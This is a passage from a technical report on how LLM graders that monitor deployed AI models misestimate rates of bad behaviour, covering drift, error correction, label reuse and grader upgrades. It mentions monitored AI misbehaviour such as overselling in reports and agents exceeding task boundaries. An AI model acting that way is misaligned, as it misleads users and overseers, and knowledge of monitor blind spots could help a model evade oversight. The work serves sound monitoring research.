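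Fu and Liu (2025), in *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?*, found even weaker consistency on one mathematics task, where Llama 3.3 70B's verdicts on the Telugu and English versions had a kappa of 0.002, no better than chance. Agreement with English was higher for European languages. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) cites a study in which models and people agreed fairly well when comparing two answers but less well when scoring a single answer, especially in Bengali and Odia. Monitors score single outputs, so a product launch in India could change a grader's error rates considerably.

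### Reporting by stratum and reweighting

The simplest remedy is to chart each stratum separately. In the worked example, the flag rate would stay at 0.95% for short chats and 3.44% for long transcripts, and only their shares would change, so an engineer could see that the mix had shifted.

Charting many strata creates more false alarms. If a company splits 10,000 weekly transcripts into 20 equal strata, each has 500, and the standard error of a 1.45% flag rate is about half a point. If each chart has a 5% chance of a false alarm, there will be at least one in 64% of weeks, so it makes sense to split only where the grader's errors or the model's behavior are known to differ. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) reports that a second model pass rejected 46% of the problems a first pass had found in real coding sessions, often because the first pass had attributed the problem to the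 agent without seeing files missing from the log. The second pass upheld 54.1% of the problems from code editor sessions and 53.4% of those from command-line sessions, so splitting by session type would not have helped.

To keep a single headline number, the company can reweight the strata to a fixed reference mix:

fixed-mix flag rate(t) = sum over s of reference share(s) × flag rate(s,t)

With 20% long transcripts as the reference, the fixed-mix rate stays at 1.45% after the traffic changes. Reweighting removes the spurious rise but not the false alarms within each stratum, so the rate is still almost three times the true rate.

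The method's estimates get noisier when a stratum shrinks. If long transcripts fell to 100 out of 10,000, the company would still give them 20% of the weight, and they alone would add a standard error of 0.36 points. A new product has no reference share. Sessions in a stratum for transcripts above 50,000 tokens can also become ten times as long without changing the stratum's share.

A fixed mix can also hide real harm. In the previous section's example of traffic drift, growth in coding raised the true rate by half, but the fixed-mix flag rate would have stayed at 2.08%. The fixed-mix rate shows whether something changed within the strata, but the company still needs the raw rate, corrected for grader errors, to know how much bad behavior its users encounter.

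### Regression on length or style

A regression can adjust for several features at once without splitting the traffic into tiny cells. In a simple version, the log-odds of a flag (the logarithm of the chance of a flag divided by the chance of no flag) depend on the period and on two features of the output:

log-odds of a flag = baseline + period effect + b × length + c × markdown

The period effect is the change that length and markdown don't account for. Chatbot rankings adopted a similar adjustment in 2024 with length-controlled win rates, which remove the part of a model's score that a regression attributes to length. According to *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026), this brought automatic rankings closer to human ones. Other researchers then argued that longer answers win mainly because they contain more information. If so, the adjustment also removes some deserved credit.

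The equation assumes that length has a steady effect, which may be wrong. NemotronGuardV2-8B, one of the *LongGuard* models, caught 64% of unsafe passages at the shortest length, 17% at about 4,000 words and 25% at about 32,000, a pattern that a straight line would fit badly.

The choice of what to adjust for can also be questionable. *LLM-Powered Benchmark Factory* (2025) adjusts judge scores for the length of the judge's own written explanation, on the theory that longer explanations lead to more errors. But a judge may also write more when there is more wrong with the answer, in which case the adjustment would reduce the penalty for the worst answers.

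Monitoring has the same problem whenever the behavior makes outputs longer. Overselling, for example, lengthens reports because unsupported claims take up space. Suppose the grader's false-alarm rate is 0.5% at every length, and the true rate of overselling is 0.5% in short reports and 3.28% in long ones. The flag rates are again 0.95% and 3.44%. If a model update raises the share of long reports from 20% to 40%, the overall flag rate again goes from 1.45% to 1.94%. Every number on the company's charts matches the first example, but now the true rate has risen by half, from 1.06% to 1.61%. Reweighting by length or adding length to a regression would remove the whole increase in the flag rate, even though overselling had become more common.

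Human reviewers could quickly tell the two cases apart by checking 50 flagged long outputs. About 7 of the flags would be correct in the first case and about 43 in the second.

The regression needs human labels to give a more general answer. Dubois, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *Skewed Score*, propose fitting human and model graders together and giving each its own length effect. If people also judge longer outputs to be worse, the part of the effect they share with the model is probably real, and only the excess in the model's scores is bias. They demonstrate the method on simulated data. *Play Favorites* (2025) uses human ratings in a regression on real judge scores, with a separate length term for each judge, and finds that the scores rise with length. If the behavior is rare, though, a random sample of labeled outputs would include too few bad ones to show how the true rate changes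 with length.

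## Correcting a flag rate for grader errors when the data have shifted

Human labels allow a more direct correction than reweighting. If people have labelled some of the outputs that the grader scored, a company can estimate how often the grader is wrong and correct the flag rate accordingly. The Rogan–Gladen estimator uses the grader's measured sensitivity and specificity, while prediction-powered inference uses its measured average error. Both methods work when the labelled outputs resemble current traffic, but they fail under different conditions after a shift.

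### Solving the equation for the true rate

The flag rate equals the false-alarm rate plus the true rate times J. Subtracting the false-alarm rate and dividing by J gives the estimator:

true rate = (flag rate + specificity − 1) / J

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this formula in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. For a grader with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.99, a flag rate of 1.89% gives a corrected rate of (0.0189 + 0.99 − 1) / 0.89, or 1%.

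The size of the correction depends on how common the behavior is. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applies it to a GPT-5.4 judge that decided whether pairs of peer reviewers had made the same criticism, with a sensitivity of 87.1% and a specificity of 96.8%. At those error rates, a raw rate of 5% becomes 2.1%, while a raw rate of 20% hardly changes because the misses and false alarms cancel. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) gives the general rule that the raw rate is too high when the true rate is below (1 − specificity) / (2 − sensitivity − specificity), and too low when it is above. For the grader with a J of 0.89, that threshold is about 9%, so its raw flag rate overstates how common any rarer behavior is.

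The formula works poorly when a grader misses nearly every defect. In one part of *Catching One in Five* (2026), which examines graders of deployed transaction agents, the grader flagged nothing, so rescaling its flag rate could not recover the defects. When such a grader does flag something, the correction is very large. If it catches about a fifth of defects, a flag rate of 10% implies a true rate between 29% and 56%, which the paper offers only as an order-of-magnitude estimate.

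The estimate also has sampling error from three places: the transcripts behind the flag rate, the clean labelled outputs behind the specificity, and the bad labelled outputs behind the sensitivity. Lee and colleagues combine them with the delta method, which approximates how small errors in the inputs carry through to the result. A small error in the flag rate changes the estimate by 1/J times as much. For specificity the multiplier is (1 − true rate)/J, and for sensitivity it is −(true rate)/J. Squaring each multiplier, multiplying it by the variance of its input and adding the results gives:

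variance = [f(1 − f)/n + (1 − r)² × sp(1 − sp)/m₀ + r² × se(1 − se)/m₁] / J²

Here f is the flag rate on n transcripts, r is the true rate, sp and se are specificity and sensitivity, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of clean and bad labelled outputs.

Dividing by J² makes the corrected rate less precise when the grader is weak. With the same sampling errors in the inputs, a J of 0.3 gives a standard error three times as large as a J of 0.9. When the behavior is rare, nearly all the calibration error comes from the specificity estimate. At a true rate of 1%, overstating the specificity by one point raises the corrected rate by 1.1 points, while overstating the sensitivity by ten points lowers it by 0.1 points.

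Lee and colleagues tested the formula on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two chatbot answers. They used GPT-4.1-mini as the judge and a random 10% of the human votes for calibration, repeating the split 100 times. The correction removed most of the bias in the win rates of all six models, and the 95% intervals contained the true win rate in 95% to 99% of trials. But the intervals were 18 to 27 percentage points wide. That is tolerable for a win rate near 50%, but too wide to be useful for a behavior that occurs 1% of the time.

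### Subtracting the grader's average error

Prediction-powered inference, which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, skips sensitivity and specificity. It starts from the flag rate on all traffic and subtracts the average gap between the grader and the human reviewers on the labelled outputs, counting a flag or a "bad" label as 1 and anything else as 0:

true rate = flag rate on all traffic − average of (grader's verdict − human label)

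Suppose reviewers label 10,000 random transcripts and find 100 bad ones. The grader flagged 90 of those and 99 of the 9,900 clean ones, for 189 flags in total. Its flag rate is 0.89 points higher than the reviewers' rate of bad transcripts, and subtracting that gap from a flag rate of 1.89% gives 1%.

A refinement called PPI++ lets the data decide how much to rely on the grader:

true rate = human rate on labelled outputs + λ × (flag rate on all traffic − flag rate on labelled outputs)

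Setting the weight λ to 1 gives the original method, and setting it to 0 ignores the grader. The λ that minimizes the variance shrinks toward zero as J does, so with a useless grader the estimate uses only the human labels. The Rogan–Gladen estimate can't drop the grader in this way, because it divides by J.

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, proved that when the labelled outputs are a random sample of the traffic, prediction-powered inference has a lower large-sample variance than Rogan–Gladen unless the grader is perfect. For yes-or-no verdicts, PPI++ reaches the lowest variance that the data allow. They also compared the methods on human votes between Claude Opus 4 and three rival models, using a tenth of the votes as labels. The 90% intervals were 27 to 30 points wide with PPI++, 35 to 44 with the original prediction-powered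 inference and 76 to 96 with Rogan–Gladen. For a percentage, an interval 96 points wide rules out almost no values. The graders were poor (J between 0.14 and 0.46), and a better grader would narrow the gap between the methods.

This evidence gives little reason to use Rogan–Gladen when fresh random labels are available, since its advantage is that it can use old labels.

### What has to stay the same

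The Rogan–Gladen estimate stays correct as long as the grader's sensitivity and specificity are the same on current traffic as in the calibration set. The true rate of bad outputs can differ between the two, so a company can add extra bad cases to the set without biasing the estimate. Prediction-powered inference needs the average gap between grader and human labels to be the same in the labelled sample as in current traffic, and the reliable way to ensure this is to draw the sample at random from that traffic. A third approach, score calibration, uses the labels to learn how likely an output with a given score is to be bad, then averages those probabilities over the traffic. It needs the relationship between score and probability to stay the same, which is the second of the two assumptions that Wu and Resnick compared in their simulations.

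Lee and colleagues simulated a change in how common positive cases are by holding the true rate at 50% in the test data and varying it from 25% to 75% in the calibration data. Rogan–Gladen stayed unbiased, while prediction-powered inference and score calibration both gave wrong estimates as the two rates diverged.

In *Causal Judge Evaluation*, Landesberg and Narayan (2025) found the same pattern on real preference data, although they were promoting a rival method based on score calibration. They kept the share of positive cases in the test set at about 51% and changed it in the calibration set. Rogan–Gladen's average bias stayed below 0.007 throughout. Their method was off by −0.14 when positives made up 30% of the calibration set and by +0.14 at 70%. Without a shift, their method was much more precise, with a typical error of 0.009 compared with 0.032, partly because it uses the grader's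 full score where Rogan–Gladen uses only a yes or no.

These experiments show that Rogan–Gladen handles a change in the true rate, but not that a live grader's sensitivity and specificity stay fixed, because changing only the class balance affects neither. Lee and colleagues defend this assumption by arguing that the same judge, with the same prompt, usually scores both datasets. This argument is weak because an unchanged grader's error rates can change whenever the outputs do. They acknowledge in their appendix that length, style or the type of prompt could break the assumption.

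The next table shows what happens when a company keeps using old labels. The company calibrated all three methods when the true rate was 1%, the sensitivity 0.9 and the specificity 0.99. For score calibration, the grader's only scores are "flag" and "pass".

| What changed since calibration | True rate now | Flag rate | Rogan–Gladen | Prediction-powered | Score calibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
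| The behavior doubled | 2% | 2.78% | 2.00% | 1.89% | 1.42% |
| The false-alarm rate doubled | 1% | 2.88% | 2.11% | 1.99% | 1.47% |
| The behavior doubled and sensitivity halved | 2% | 1.88% | 0.99% | 0.99% | 1.00% |

Rogan–Gladen is exact in the first row, where only the model drifted. It does worst in the second row, where its estimate of the behavior's rate doubles even though only the grader's errors have changed. Score calibration looks better there, but only because it understates every change, including the real one in the first row. None of the methods detects the doubling in the last row.

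### When the old correction no longer fits

In the example where long transcripts became more common, the flag rate rose from 1.45% to 1.94% while the true rate stayed at 0.5%. A stale correction would make that alarm more convincing. A company that had measured a specificity of 0.99 before the change would get the right answer in the first period:

(0.01445 + 0.99 − 1) / 0.89 = 0.5%

If it kept using 0.99 in the second period, it would get:

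(0.01943 + 0.99 − 1) / 0.89 = 1.06%

The raw flag rate rose by a third, while the corrected rate more than doubled. The corrected figure is still closer to the true rate than the raw 1.94% is, so the stale correction is better than none for a company interested only in the level. But it is worse than none for detecting change, because subtracting the same number of false alarms from both periods leaves a smaller base, which makes the extra false alarms look like a larger proportional increase.

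Lee and colleagues suggest estimating the grader's error rates separately for groups such as short and long responses, correcting each group's flag rate and then combining the results. It solves this example, because with the right specificity for each length, the corrected rate is 0.5% for both short chats and long transcripts in both periods. It also recovers the real rise in the overselling example, because labelled long reports would give a false-alarm rate of 0.5% instead of 3%. The method only corrects for features that someone thought to label separately, and each further split needs its own labels.

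Real graders can shift by much more than this. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) tests a grader that looks for omissions in AI-written medical notes and flags any note scoring below 10. The grader wrongly flagged 2% to 10% of the clean notes in the test sets, but 44% of real notes with no known errors. Its false-alarm rate on real notes ranged from 30% to 71% across three note-writing products. A correction based on the test sets would have counted at least a third of the clean real notes as faulty.

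Landesberg and Narayan propose an audit before any reuse, in which the company labels a few outputs from each new model or time period and tests whether the corrected scores are right on average. If the test fails, the company recalibrates or stops reporting an absolute rate. In their main benchmark, where GPT-5 supplied the reference labels, a deliberately unhelpful model failed the test because its calibrated scores were too high by 0.31. They describe passing as necessary but not sufficient, since errors in different groups can cancel. Small shifts also take many labels to detect. In the example with long transcripts, the average gap between grader and human widens from 0.94 to 1.44 points, and detecting a change of that size at two standard errors would take about 2,400 fresh random labels.

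Collecting more labels from before the shift doesn't solve this problem. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026), which had 48 calibration cases for each system it compared, notes that a larger set would narrow the interval but not remove the assumption that the calibration results carry over. The paper also tests how much error its conclusions could survive. When it allowed each system's rate to be wrong by five points in either direction, only one of three comparisons kept its sign. A company could run a similar test before a rollback by working out how far specificity would have to fall to explain the whole alarm. In the example above, a fall of half a point would be enough, which is a reason to hesitate before rolling back.

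### Using the old model's labels for a new model

Companies are most tempted to reuse labels when they release a new model, because they already have labelled outputs from the old one. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested this kind of reuse with two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark with an answer key. Two graders, Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B, read each question and the model's reasoning with the final answer removed, and judged whether the reasoning led to the right answer. The estimated rate is therefore the model's accuracy, and sensitivity is the probability that the grader accepts a correct response.

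The graders' J depended on both the subject and the model they were grading:

| Subject | Mistral Large on Gemma 3 | Mistral Large on Qwen 2.5 | Gemma 4 on Gemma 3 | Gemma 4 on Qwen 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math | 0.40 | 0.52 | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| Biology | 0.09 | 0.38 | 0.18 | 0.53 |
| Law | 0.14 | 0.18 | 0.39 | 0.49 |
| Engineering | 0.34 | 0.45 | 0.37 | 0.43 |

Both graders did worse on Gemma 3's answers than on Qwen's in every subject, though the difference was clearly larger than chance only in biology. Mistral Large barely distinguished correct from wrong answers in Gemma 3's biology set, accepting 75% of the correct ones and 65% of the wrong ones.

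Fiedler treated Qwen as the established model and applied the error rates from its labelled answers to both models. In biology, Gemma 3 was in fact 4.8 points more accurate. With Mistral Large as the grader, the methods gave these estimates of its lead:

| Method | Estimated lead | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Raw grader verdicts | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Rogan–Gladen, Qwen's labels for both | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
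| Rogan–Gladen, each model's own labels | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| PPI++, each model's own labels | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

The raw verdicts favored the wrong model by 13 points. Using Qwen's labels for both models increased that gap to 33 points, with an interval that excluded zero by a wide margin. When each model had its own labels, Rogan–Gladen was no longer confidently wrong, but its interval was more than 100 points wide. Only PPI++ identified the better model, and it overstated the lead threefold. With J this low, PPI++ relies mostly on the human labels, and the calibration set had only about 240 biology questions, so an unlucky sample probably explains much of that error.

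Fiedler derives a formula for the error that borrowed labels cause. Written for a grader calibrated on an old model and applied to a new one, it is:

error = [true rate × change in sensitivity − (1 − true rate) × change in specificity] / old J

In the formula, the true rate is the new model's, and each change is the new model's value minus the old model's. On the math questions, where the mismatch was milder, the formula accounts for −5.4 points of the actual −7.3-point error in Gemma 3's accuracy. Because the formula divides by J, small mismatches matter a lot when the grader is weak. With a J of 0.1, a one-point mismatch in specificity can shift the estimate by nearly ten points.

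Fiedler observes that changes in sensitivity matter more than changes in specificity when a model is right more than half the time. But when a monitored behavior has a true rate of 1%, specificity carries 99% of the weight.

When the only labels come from the old model's outputs, PPI++ corrects the new model's flag rate no better than Rogan–Gladen does. If the grader's error rates are the same for both models, the models' flag rates differ by J times the difference in their true rates. Recovering the true difference therefore requires λ to equal 1/J, and Fiedler shows that PPI++ with this λ is algebraically identical to Rogan–Gladen. PPI++ has an advantage only when there are labels on the new model's outputs.

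Fiedler recommends comparing J for the two models before sharing labels. This check gave a clear warning in biology but not in math, where the interval for the difference in J included zero. Yet with Mistral Large, the shared correction put Gemma 3 behind by 8.9 points, with an interval from −15.6 to −3.0, when the models were practically tied. The check also requires labels on the new model's outputs, so, as Fiedler acknowledges, it brings back some of the labeling that sharing was meant to avoid. Once a company has those labels, it might as well use them for PPI++.

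### The number of labels a rare behavior needs

Suppose the true rate is 1%, specificity is 0.99, J is 0.89, and the company has labelled 200 clean outputs. The variance formula then gives the corrected rate a 95% margin of about ±1.5 percentage points from the uncertainty in specificity alone. Narrowing that margin to ±0.25 percentage points requires about 7,500 clean outputs.

With only 200, the grader would make two false alarms on average. About one time in seven it makes none, and the corrected rate is 2.1%. About as often it makes four or more, and the corrected rate falls below zero. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) reports that, with only three negative labels for one film catalog, three of its four corrected rates were negative. Truncating such results at zero does not make them more informative.

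The correction can make the flag rate less accurate. Fiedler cites a 2003 analysis by Matthias Greiner, written for veterinary epidemiologists, showing that a Rogan–Gladen estimate can have a larger average squared error than the uncorrected rate. In this example, the raw flag rate is 0.89 points too high, and the corrected rate's typical error is larger than that with fewer than about 155 clean labels.

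The next table shows how many random labels each method needs for a margin of ±0.25 points, assuming the grader has scored so much traffic that the flag rate is known exactly. The numbers follow from the variance formulas of Lee and colleagues and Chen and colleagues.

| Method | Labels needed |
|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 6,100 |
| Rogan–Gladen | 8,300 |
| Prediction-powered inference | 6,700 |
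| PPI++ | 3,500 |

For a single estimate, a company that planned to use Rogan–Gladen would do better to ignore the grader and report the share of bad outputs among the labelled ones, unless the grader is accurate enough. Lee and colleagues calculate that if sensitivity and specificity are equal, J must be at least 0.71 for the corrected grader to beat human labels alone, even at a true rate of 50%, where the grader helps most. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena was accurate enough, though Claude Opus 4.6 came close. GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on AlpacaEval, an easier task.

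If the company wants an estimate every month, however, PPI++ would need 3,500 fresh labels each time, or 42,000 a year. Rogan–Gladen could use the same 8,300 labels all year, but only if the grader's errors stayed the same, which someone investigating drift cannot assume.

*Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that receives a few newly labelled cases at every time step and raises an alarm when there is strong enough evidence that the average error since the start has exceeded a limit. It keeps the chance of a false alarm below a chosen level whatever the shift, as long as the labelled cases come from the same traffic as the rest. In one experiment, a small language model began receiving questions it couldn't answer at step 200, and its average error passed the limit at step 280.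 With one labelled and 15 unlabelled questions per step, the monitor raised the alarm at about step 500, compared with about step 530 using the labels alone. When GPT-4.1 graded the unlabelled questions, the alarm came at about step 450.

So a strong grader shortened the delay by roughly a third, and a weaker one by much less. Most of the wait was for human labels. The errors in that experiment were also common, but a behavior with a true rate of 1% would appear in the labels only about once in a hundred steps, at one label per step.

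A company can reduce the amount of labelling by correcting only where the behavior is common. *Counting the Uncounted* (2026) looks for mentions of pregnancy and fetal harm in police reports of car crashes, which occur in about one report in a thousand. Because Rogan–Gladen breaks down at that rate, the paper applies it only to reports picked out by a first screen, 78% of which were real cases, and separately estimates how many the screen missed. In the monitoring example, labelling 500 random flags would be enough to estimate the share of traffic that the grader correctly flags to within about 0.08 percentage points. Estimating how many cases the grader misses, about one in every thousand transcripts it passes, would still require a separate large sample.

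Some researchers don't use the corrected rate as their main result. *ScopeBench* (2026) measures how often agents exceed the boundaries of a task. A program verifies some violations, and a judge reviews the remaining runs but flags too many of them. The paper's main results are the verified rate, which is a lower bound, and the uncorrected total. It gives the Rogan–Gladen corrected rate only to show how much the judge's errors could change the result.

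## What changes when a grader is updated or replaced

The corrections in the previous section use error rates specific to one grader. A company that replaces its grader has to estimate those rates again, even if the monitored model and its traffic have not changed. Replacements come often. Anthropic released five versions of Claude Opus between February and September 2026, as Guo (2026) notes in *Same Papers, Different Verdicts*.

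People often assume that a newer model will be a stricter grader, a better one, or both. Neither assumption holds reliably.

### The parts of a grader version

A grader version includes everything that affects whether a given output gets a flag.

| Part | Who can change it |
|---|---|
| Weights | The provider, or the company if it runs the model itself |
| Prompt and rubric | The company, though client software may add instructions of its own |
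| Decoding settings, such as temperature | The company, or the provider where the company relies on defaults |
| Parser, with its rule for unreadable answers | The company |
| Threshold | The company |
| Serving software and hardware | The provider, or the company if it runs the model itself |

Editing a grader's prompt can matter as much as changing its weights. In *Prompt-Level Drift as an Operational Monitoring Problem*, an ICLR 2026 workshop paper, Zhu had ChatGPT grade the same eight Gemini outputs with three versions of a grading prompt. With the original prompt, ChatGPT judged that all eight lacked the required three-section structure, and their average score was 0 out of 10. With the two revised prompts, it found no such failures, and the average scores were 8 and 10. Whether an output has three sections is a factual question, so either some of these verdicts were wrong or the prompts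 defined the structure differently.

Eight outputs are too few to show how often editing a grader's prompt has this effect. Zhu also made the outputs themselves worse by giving the models under test less explicit formatting instructions, which lowered their average score from 7.69 to 2.75. The shift from editing the grader's prompt was larger. Zhu advises against pooling scores from different grader prompts.

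Client software can add a prompt that the company never wrote. Guo ran Claude Opus as a reviewer of conference papers through Claude Code, Anthropic's command-line tool. Replacing the tool's system prompt with one line cut the share of papers that Opus 4.6 rated acceptable from 82% to 57%. The same edit changed none of Opus 5.5's 24 ratings, so the results of testing a prompt edit on one model version may not hold for the next.

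The parser, the software that reads a grader's verdict, is easy to overlook. Yang and colleagues had pairs of graders debate which of two answers was better. If the parser couldn't read a grader's opening verdict, it recorded a vote for answer A, and if it couldn't read a later one, it kept the previous vote. Accuracy rose by as much as 32 percentage points during the debates. The team had not saved the graders' raw responses, so they could not tell how much of the gain came from debating and how much from unreadable opening verdicts.

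### Changes behind a hosted interface

A company that runs an open-weight grader on its own servers can hold every part fixed. A company that uses a hosted grader depends on the provider to do so. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined nine providers and found that all nine offered dated or otherwise versioned model names, but only two published a central list showing which version each general name, or alias, currently pointed to. The alias "deepseek-chat" stayed the same for nineteen months while the model behind it went through ten documented releases. If a company had used that alias for its grader throughout that period, the grader would have changed repeatedly without any change to the company's own code.

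Requesting a dated version prevents this, but the provider can still change the safety classifiers around the model, how it routes requests, or the numerical precision of the weights. None of the nine providers gave customers a way to verify that the model answering their requests was the one described in its safety evaluation. Of seven companies that host other developers' models, only Together AI disclosed the precision at which it ran each model.

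Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, looked for changes in hosted models by sending the letter "x" to 189 endpoints every hour for more than four months. They compared each model's probabilities for the first token of its reply and found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open-weight models and none in OpenAI's 19 endpoints. The method is very sensitive, but it doesn't show whether the weights or the serving software changed, and these probabilities can change without altering any of a grader's flags.

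There is some evidence that a model's behavior can change while its dated version name stays the same. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) compares a pinned model's answers in June and August and finds that one component of its bias halved while a related component stayed the same. A single summary score could have hidden the change. Liu (2026), in *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics*, reports that with the grader fixed at the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, an effect that averaged 1.18 over eight runs in May was exactly zero in all eight runs in June. Liu considers an unannounced model update the only plausible explanation. That seems too confident, because a fault in the experiment's own software could also produce eight exact zeros, although Liu did check that the protocol and the endpoint were the same.

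*MOSS* (2026), a production monitor for search and recommendation systems, logs the grader's identity, average score and alert rate with every run in case the provider replaces the model without notice. The scores are more useful than the recorded name, which would not change in a silent update.

### Origin, order and resolution

Once a company knows that its grader has changed, it has to decide what to do with the new scores. Zhang and Yang base that decision on a simple model of a grader:

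score = g(w · z + b)

In this formula, z is a list of the grader's assessments of an output on separate criteria, such as the soundness and novelty of a research proposal. The weights w determine how much each criterion counts, b is a fixed offset, and g is an increasing function that converts the total to the scoring scale. A new version of the grader can change any of w, b, and g.

| Change | What moves | Signature | Remedy |
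|---|---|---|---|
| Origin | The offset b | Scores shift together and keep their order | Calibrate: convert old scores to the new scale |
| Order | The weights w | Some pairs of outputs trade places | Rescore the old outputs with the new grader |
| Resolution | The slope of g | Scores bunch on a few values | Withhold the new grader |

Calibration cannot correct for a new grader that ranks outputs in a different order. Suppose the old grader gave 6 to both a sound but unoriginal proposal and an original but flawed one. If the new grader puts more weight on soundness, it might give them 7 and 5. No formula based only on the old score can convert 6 to both 7 and 5. Zhang and Yang prove that, if the assessments vary freely enough, a single increasing conversion from old scores to new ones exists only when both versions weigh the criteria in the same proportions.

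In a resolution failure, the new scores lack the information needed to convert them to match the old ones, so the company has to keep the old grader or find a prompt that works with the new one.

### Three upgrades on the same proposals

Zhang and Yang tested the model on 348 research proposals derived from machine-learning conference submissions, with soundness scores and verified weaknesses from human reviewers. They set aside 48 as an anchor set: 12 clean, 12 flawed and 24 chosen without regard to defects. They then compared neighboring versions from three open-weight families, holding each version's exact weights, the prompt and the decoding settings fixed. The table gives score shifts in standard deviations (SD).

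| | Qwen 3.5 → 3.6 | Gemma 3 → 4 | Mistral-Small 3.1 → 3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shift on anchors | 0.31 more lenient | 0.30 stricter | 0.65 more lenient |
| Shift on other proposals | 0.33 more lenient | 0.11 stricter | 0.45 more lenient |
| Gap between clean and flawed anchors | 1.88 → 3.17 | 1.00 → 3.92 | 0.73 → 0.24 |
| Share of the top 30% that changed | 37% | 39% | 59% |

Some of the turnover in the top 30% is noise, because a grader with a nonzero temperature can score the same proposal differently on a second run. Zhang and Yang ran each version twice and found 12 to 35 points more turnover between versions than between two runs of the same version.

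The change between the two Qwen versions was mainly a shift in the zero point of the scoring scale. A conversion fitted to at least 40 randomly chosen proposals typically removed about three quarters or more of the average shift, but it was little help in predicting which individual proposals' scores would change. Much of the change in individual scores was probably noise, because the differences between the two versions on single proposals hardly repeated from one run to the next.

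Gemma's average score changed little between versions, but its scores for weak and strong proposals moved in opposite directions. The new version, Gemma 4, was 0.80 SD stricter on the third of proposals that reviewers had rated lowest, 0.20 SD more lenient on the middle third and 0.43 SD more lenient on the top third. Adding a constant to every old score can't reproduce this pattern. However, the same pattern would be expected if the grader had become better at telling weak proposals from strong ones, and Gemma 4's scores correlated more strongly with human soundness scores (0.59) than those of any other version tested (0.29 to 0.35). A change in how a grader ranks proposals therefore makes old and new scores hard to compare, but it doesn't necessarily mean that the new grader is worse.

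Mistral 3.2 gave 93% of proposals the same score, but its written reasons were still specific to each proposal. When Zhang and Yang asked it only to list defects, its lists separated flawed proposals from clean ones better than its predecessor's did. The model failed when turning its assessment into a number. Changing the temperature did not help, but rewording the prompt without changing its meaning restored some of the variation in its scores. The same version's scores did not collapse on 48 code-review items, where the most common score made up 31% of the total. A company could therefore approve a grader after testing it on one kind of material and then find it useless on another.

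The shifts may have occurred because the newer versions knew more about the research. To test this, Zhang and Yang gave both versions of Qwen and Gemma identical lists of facts about each proposal. The gap between versions shrank by only 0.06 SD, with an interval that included zero. Lists of general background facts, used as a placebo, shrank it by 0.11 to 0.17 SD, so the format of the extra text seems to have mattered more than its content. The test was limited, however, because the factual lists covered only about 5% of the weaknesses that reviewers had identified and so left out most of what should have determined the score. Lists of actual defects covered 29% and appeared to reduce the gap for Qwen, but this result did not replicate with Mistral.

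The two versions may also respond to different features of the same proposal. When another model compared the written reasons behind scores that had moved by at least a point, it rated the substance unchanged in 46% of cases for Qwen, 19% for Gemma and 16% for Mistral. The formula assumes that both versions make the same assessments z, so it is more useful for choosing remedies than for explaining how a grader works.

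### A check before deployment

Zhang and Yang propose running both the old and new versions of the grader on the anchor set, which takes about 200 calls, before the new one scores anything important. A company should withhold the new version if more than half its scores are identical or if the gap between clean and flawed anchors is below 0.30 SD. If the two versions agree with each other on the ranking of outputs less than each agrees with itself on a repeat run, the company should rescore the old outputs or keep the old grader. If neither problem appears but the versions disagree on more than 10% of pass-or-fail decisions, it should calibrate.

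The concentration test was important because the gap test alone caught Mistral's collapse only 51% of the time when Zhang and Yang resampled the anchors. Mistral gave 93% of its scores the same value, which is far past any reasonable limit on concentration. About 24 anchors were enough for graders that still worked, as long as the set included both clean and flawed examples.

The team set these limits after seeing much of the data from the three upgrades, so they tested them on GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5. On the anchors, GPT-5.5 was 0.45 SD stricter, still separated clean from flawed proposals well, and disagreed with GPT-5.4 on 12.5% of acceptances. Under the limits, this result called for calibration. On 220 other proposals, the shift was 0.73 SD and the disagreement was 33%, so the problem was real but larger than the anchor results indicated. Calibration reduced the disagreement to 19%.

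This was a weaker test of the full procedure than it appears, because the rule the team fixed in advance for the GPT pair covered only the clean–flawed gap and the pass-or-fail decisions. GPT-5.4's and GPT-5.5's rankings of the anchors agreed at 0.85 (Kendall's tau, where 1 means identical order), while repeat runs of each version agreed at 0.89 and 0.92. Under the written procedure, this is an order change and requires rescoring. Qwen's upgrade fails the same test, because the two versions agreed at 0.61 while repeat runs agreed at 0.68 or higher. Two different models will rarely agree as closely as one model agrees with itself, so a company that followed the procedure literally would rescore after almost every upgrade. Requiring a minimum drop in agreement would make the test more useful.

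### Whether newer graders are stricter or better

The best evidence that newer graders are stricter comes from Guo, who had twenty models review papers submitted to ICLR 2027 while the human decisions were pending. Ratings ran from 1 to 4, with 3 and 4 on the accept side. On 183 randomly chosen papers, Claude Opus 4.6 put 62% on the accept side and Opus 5.5 put 10% there. On 60 papers, the share fell from 68% with Gemini 3.8 Flash to 15% with Gemini 4 Hydrogen. No paper moved up in either comparison.

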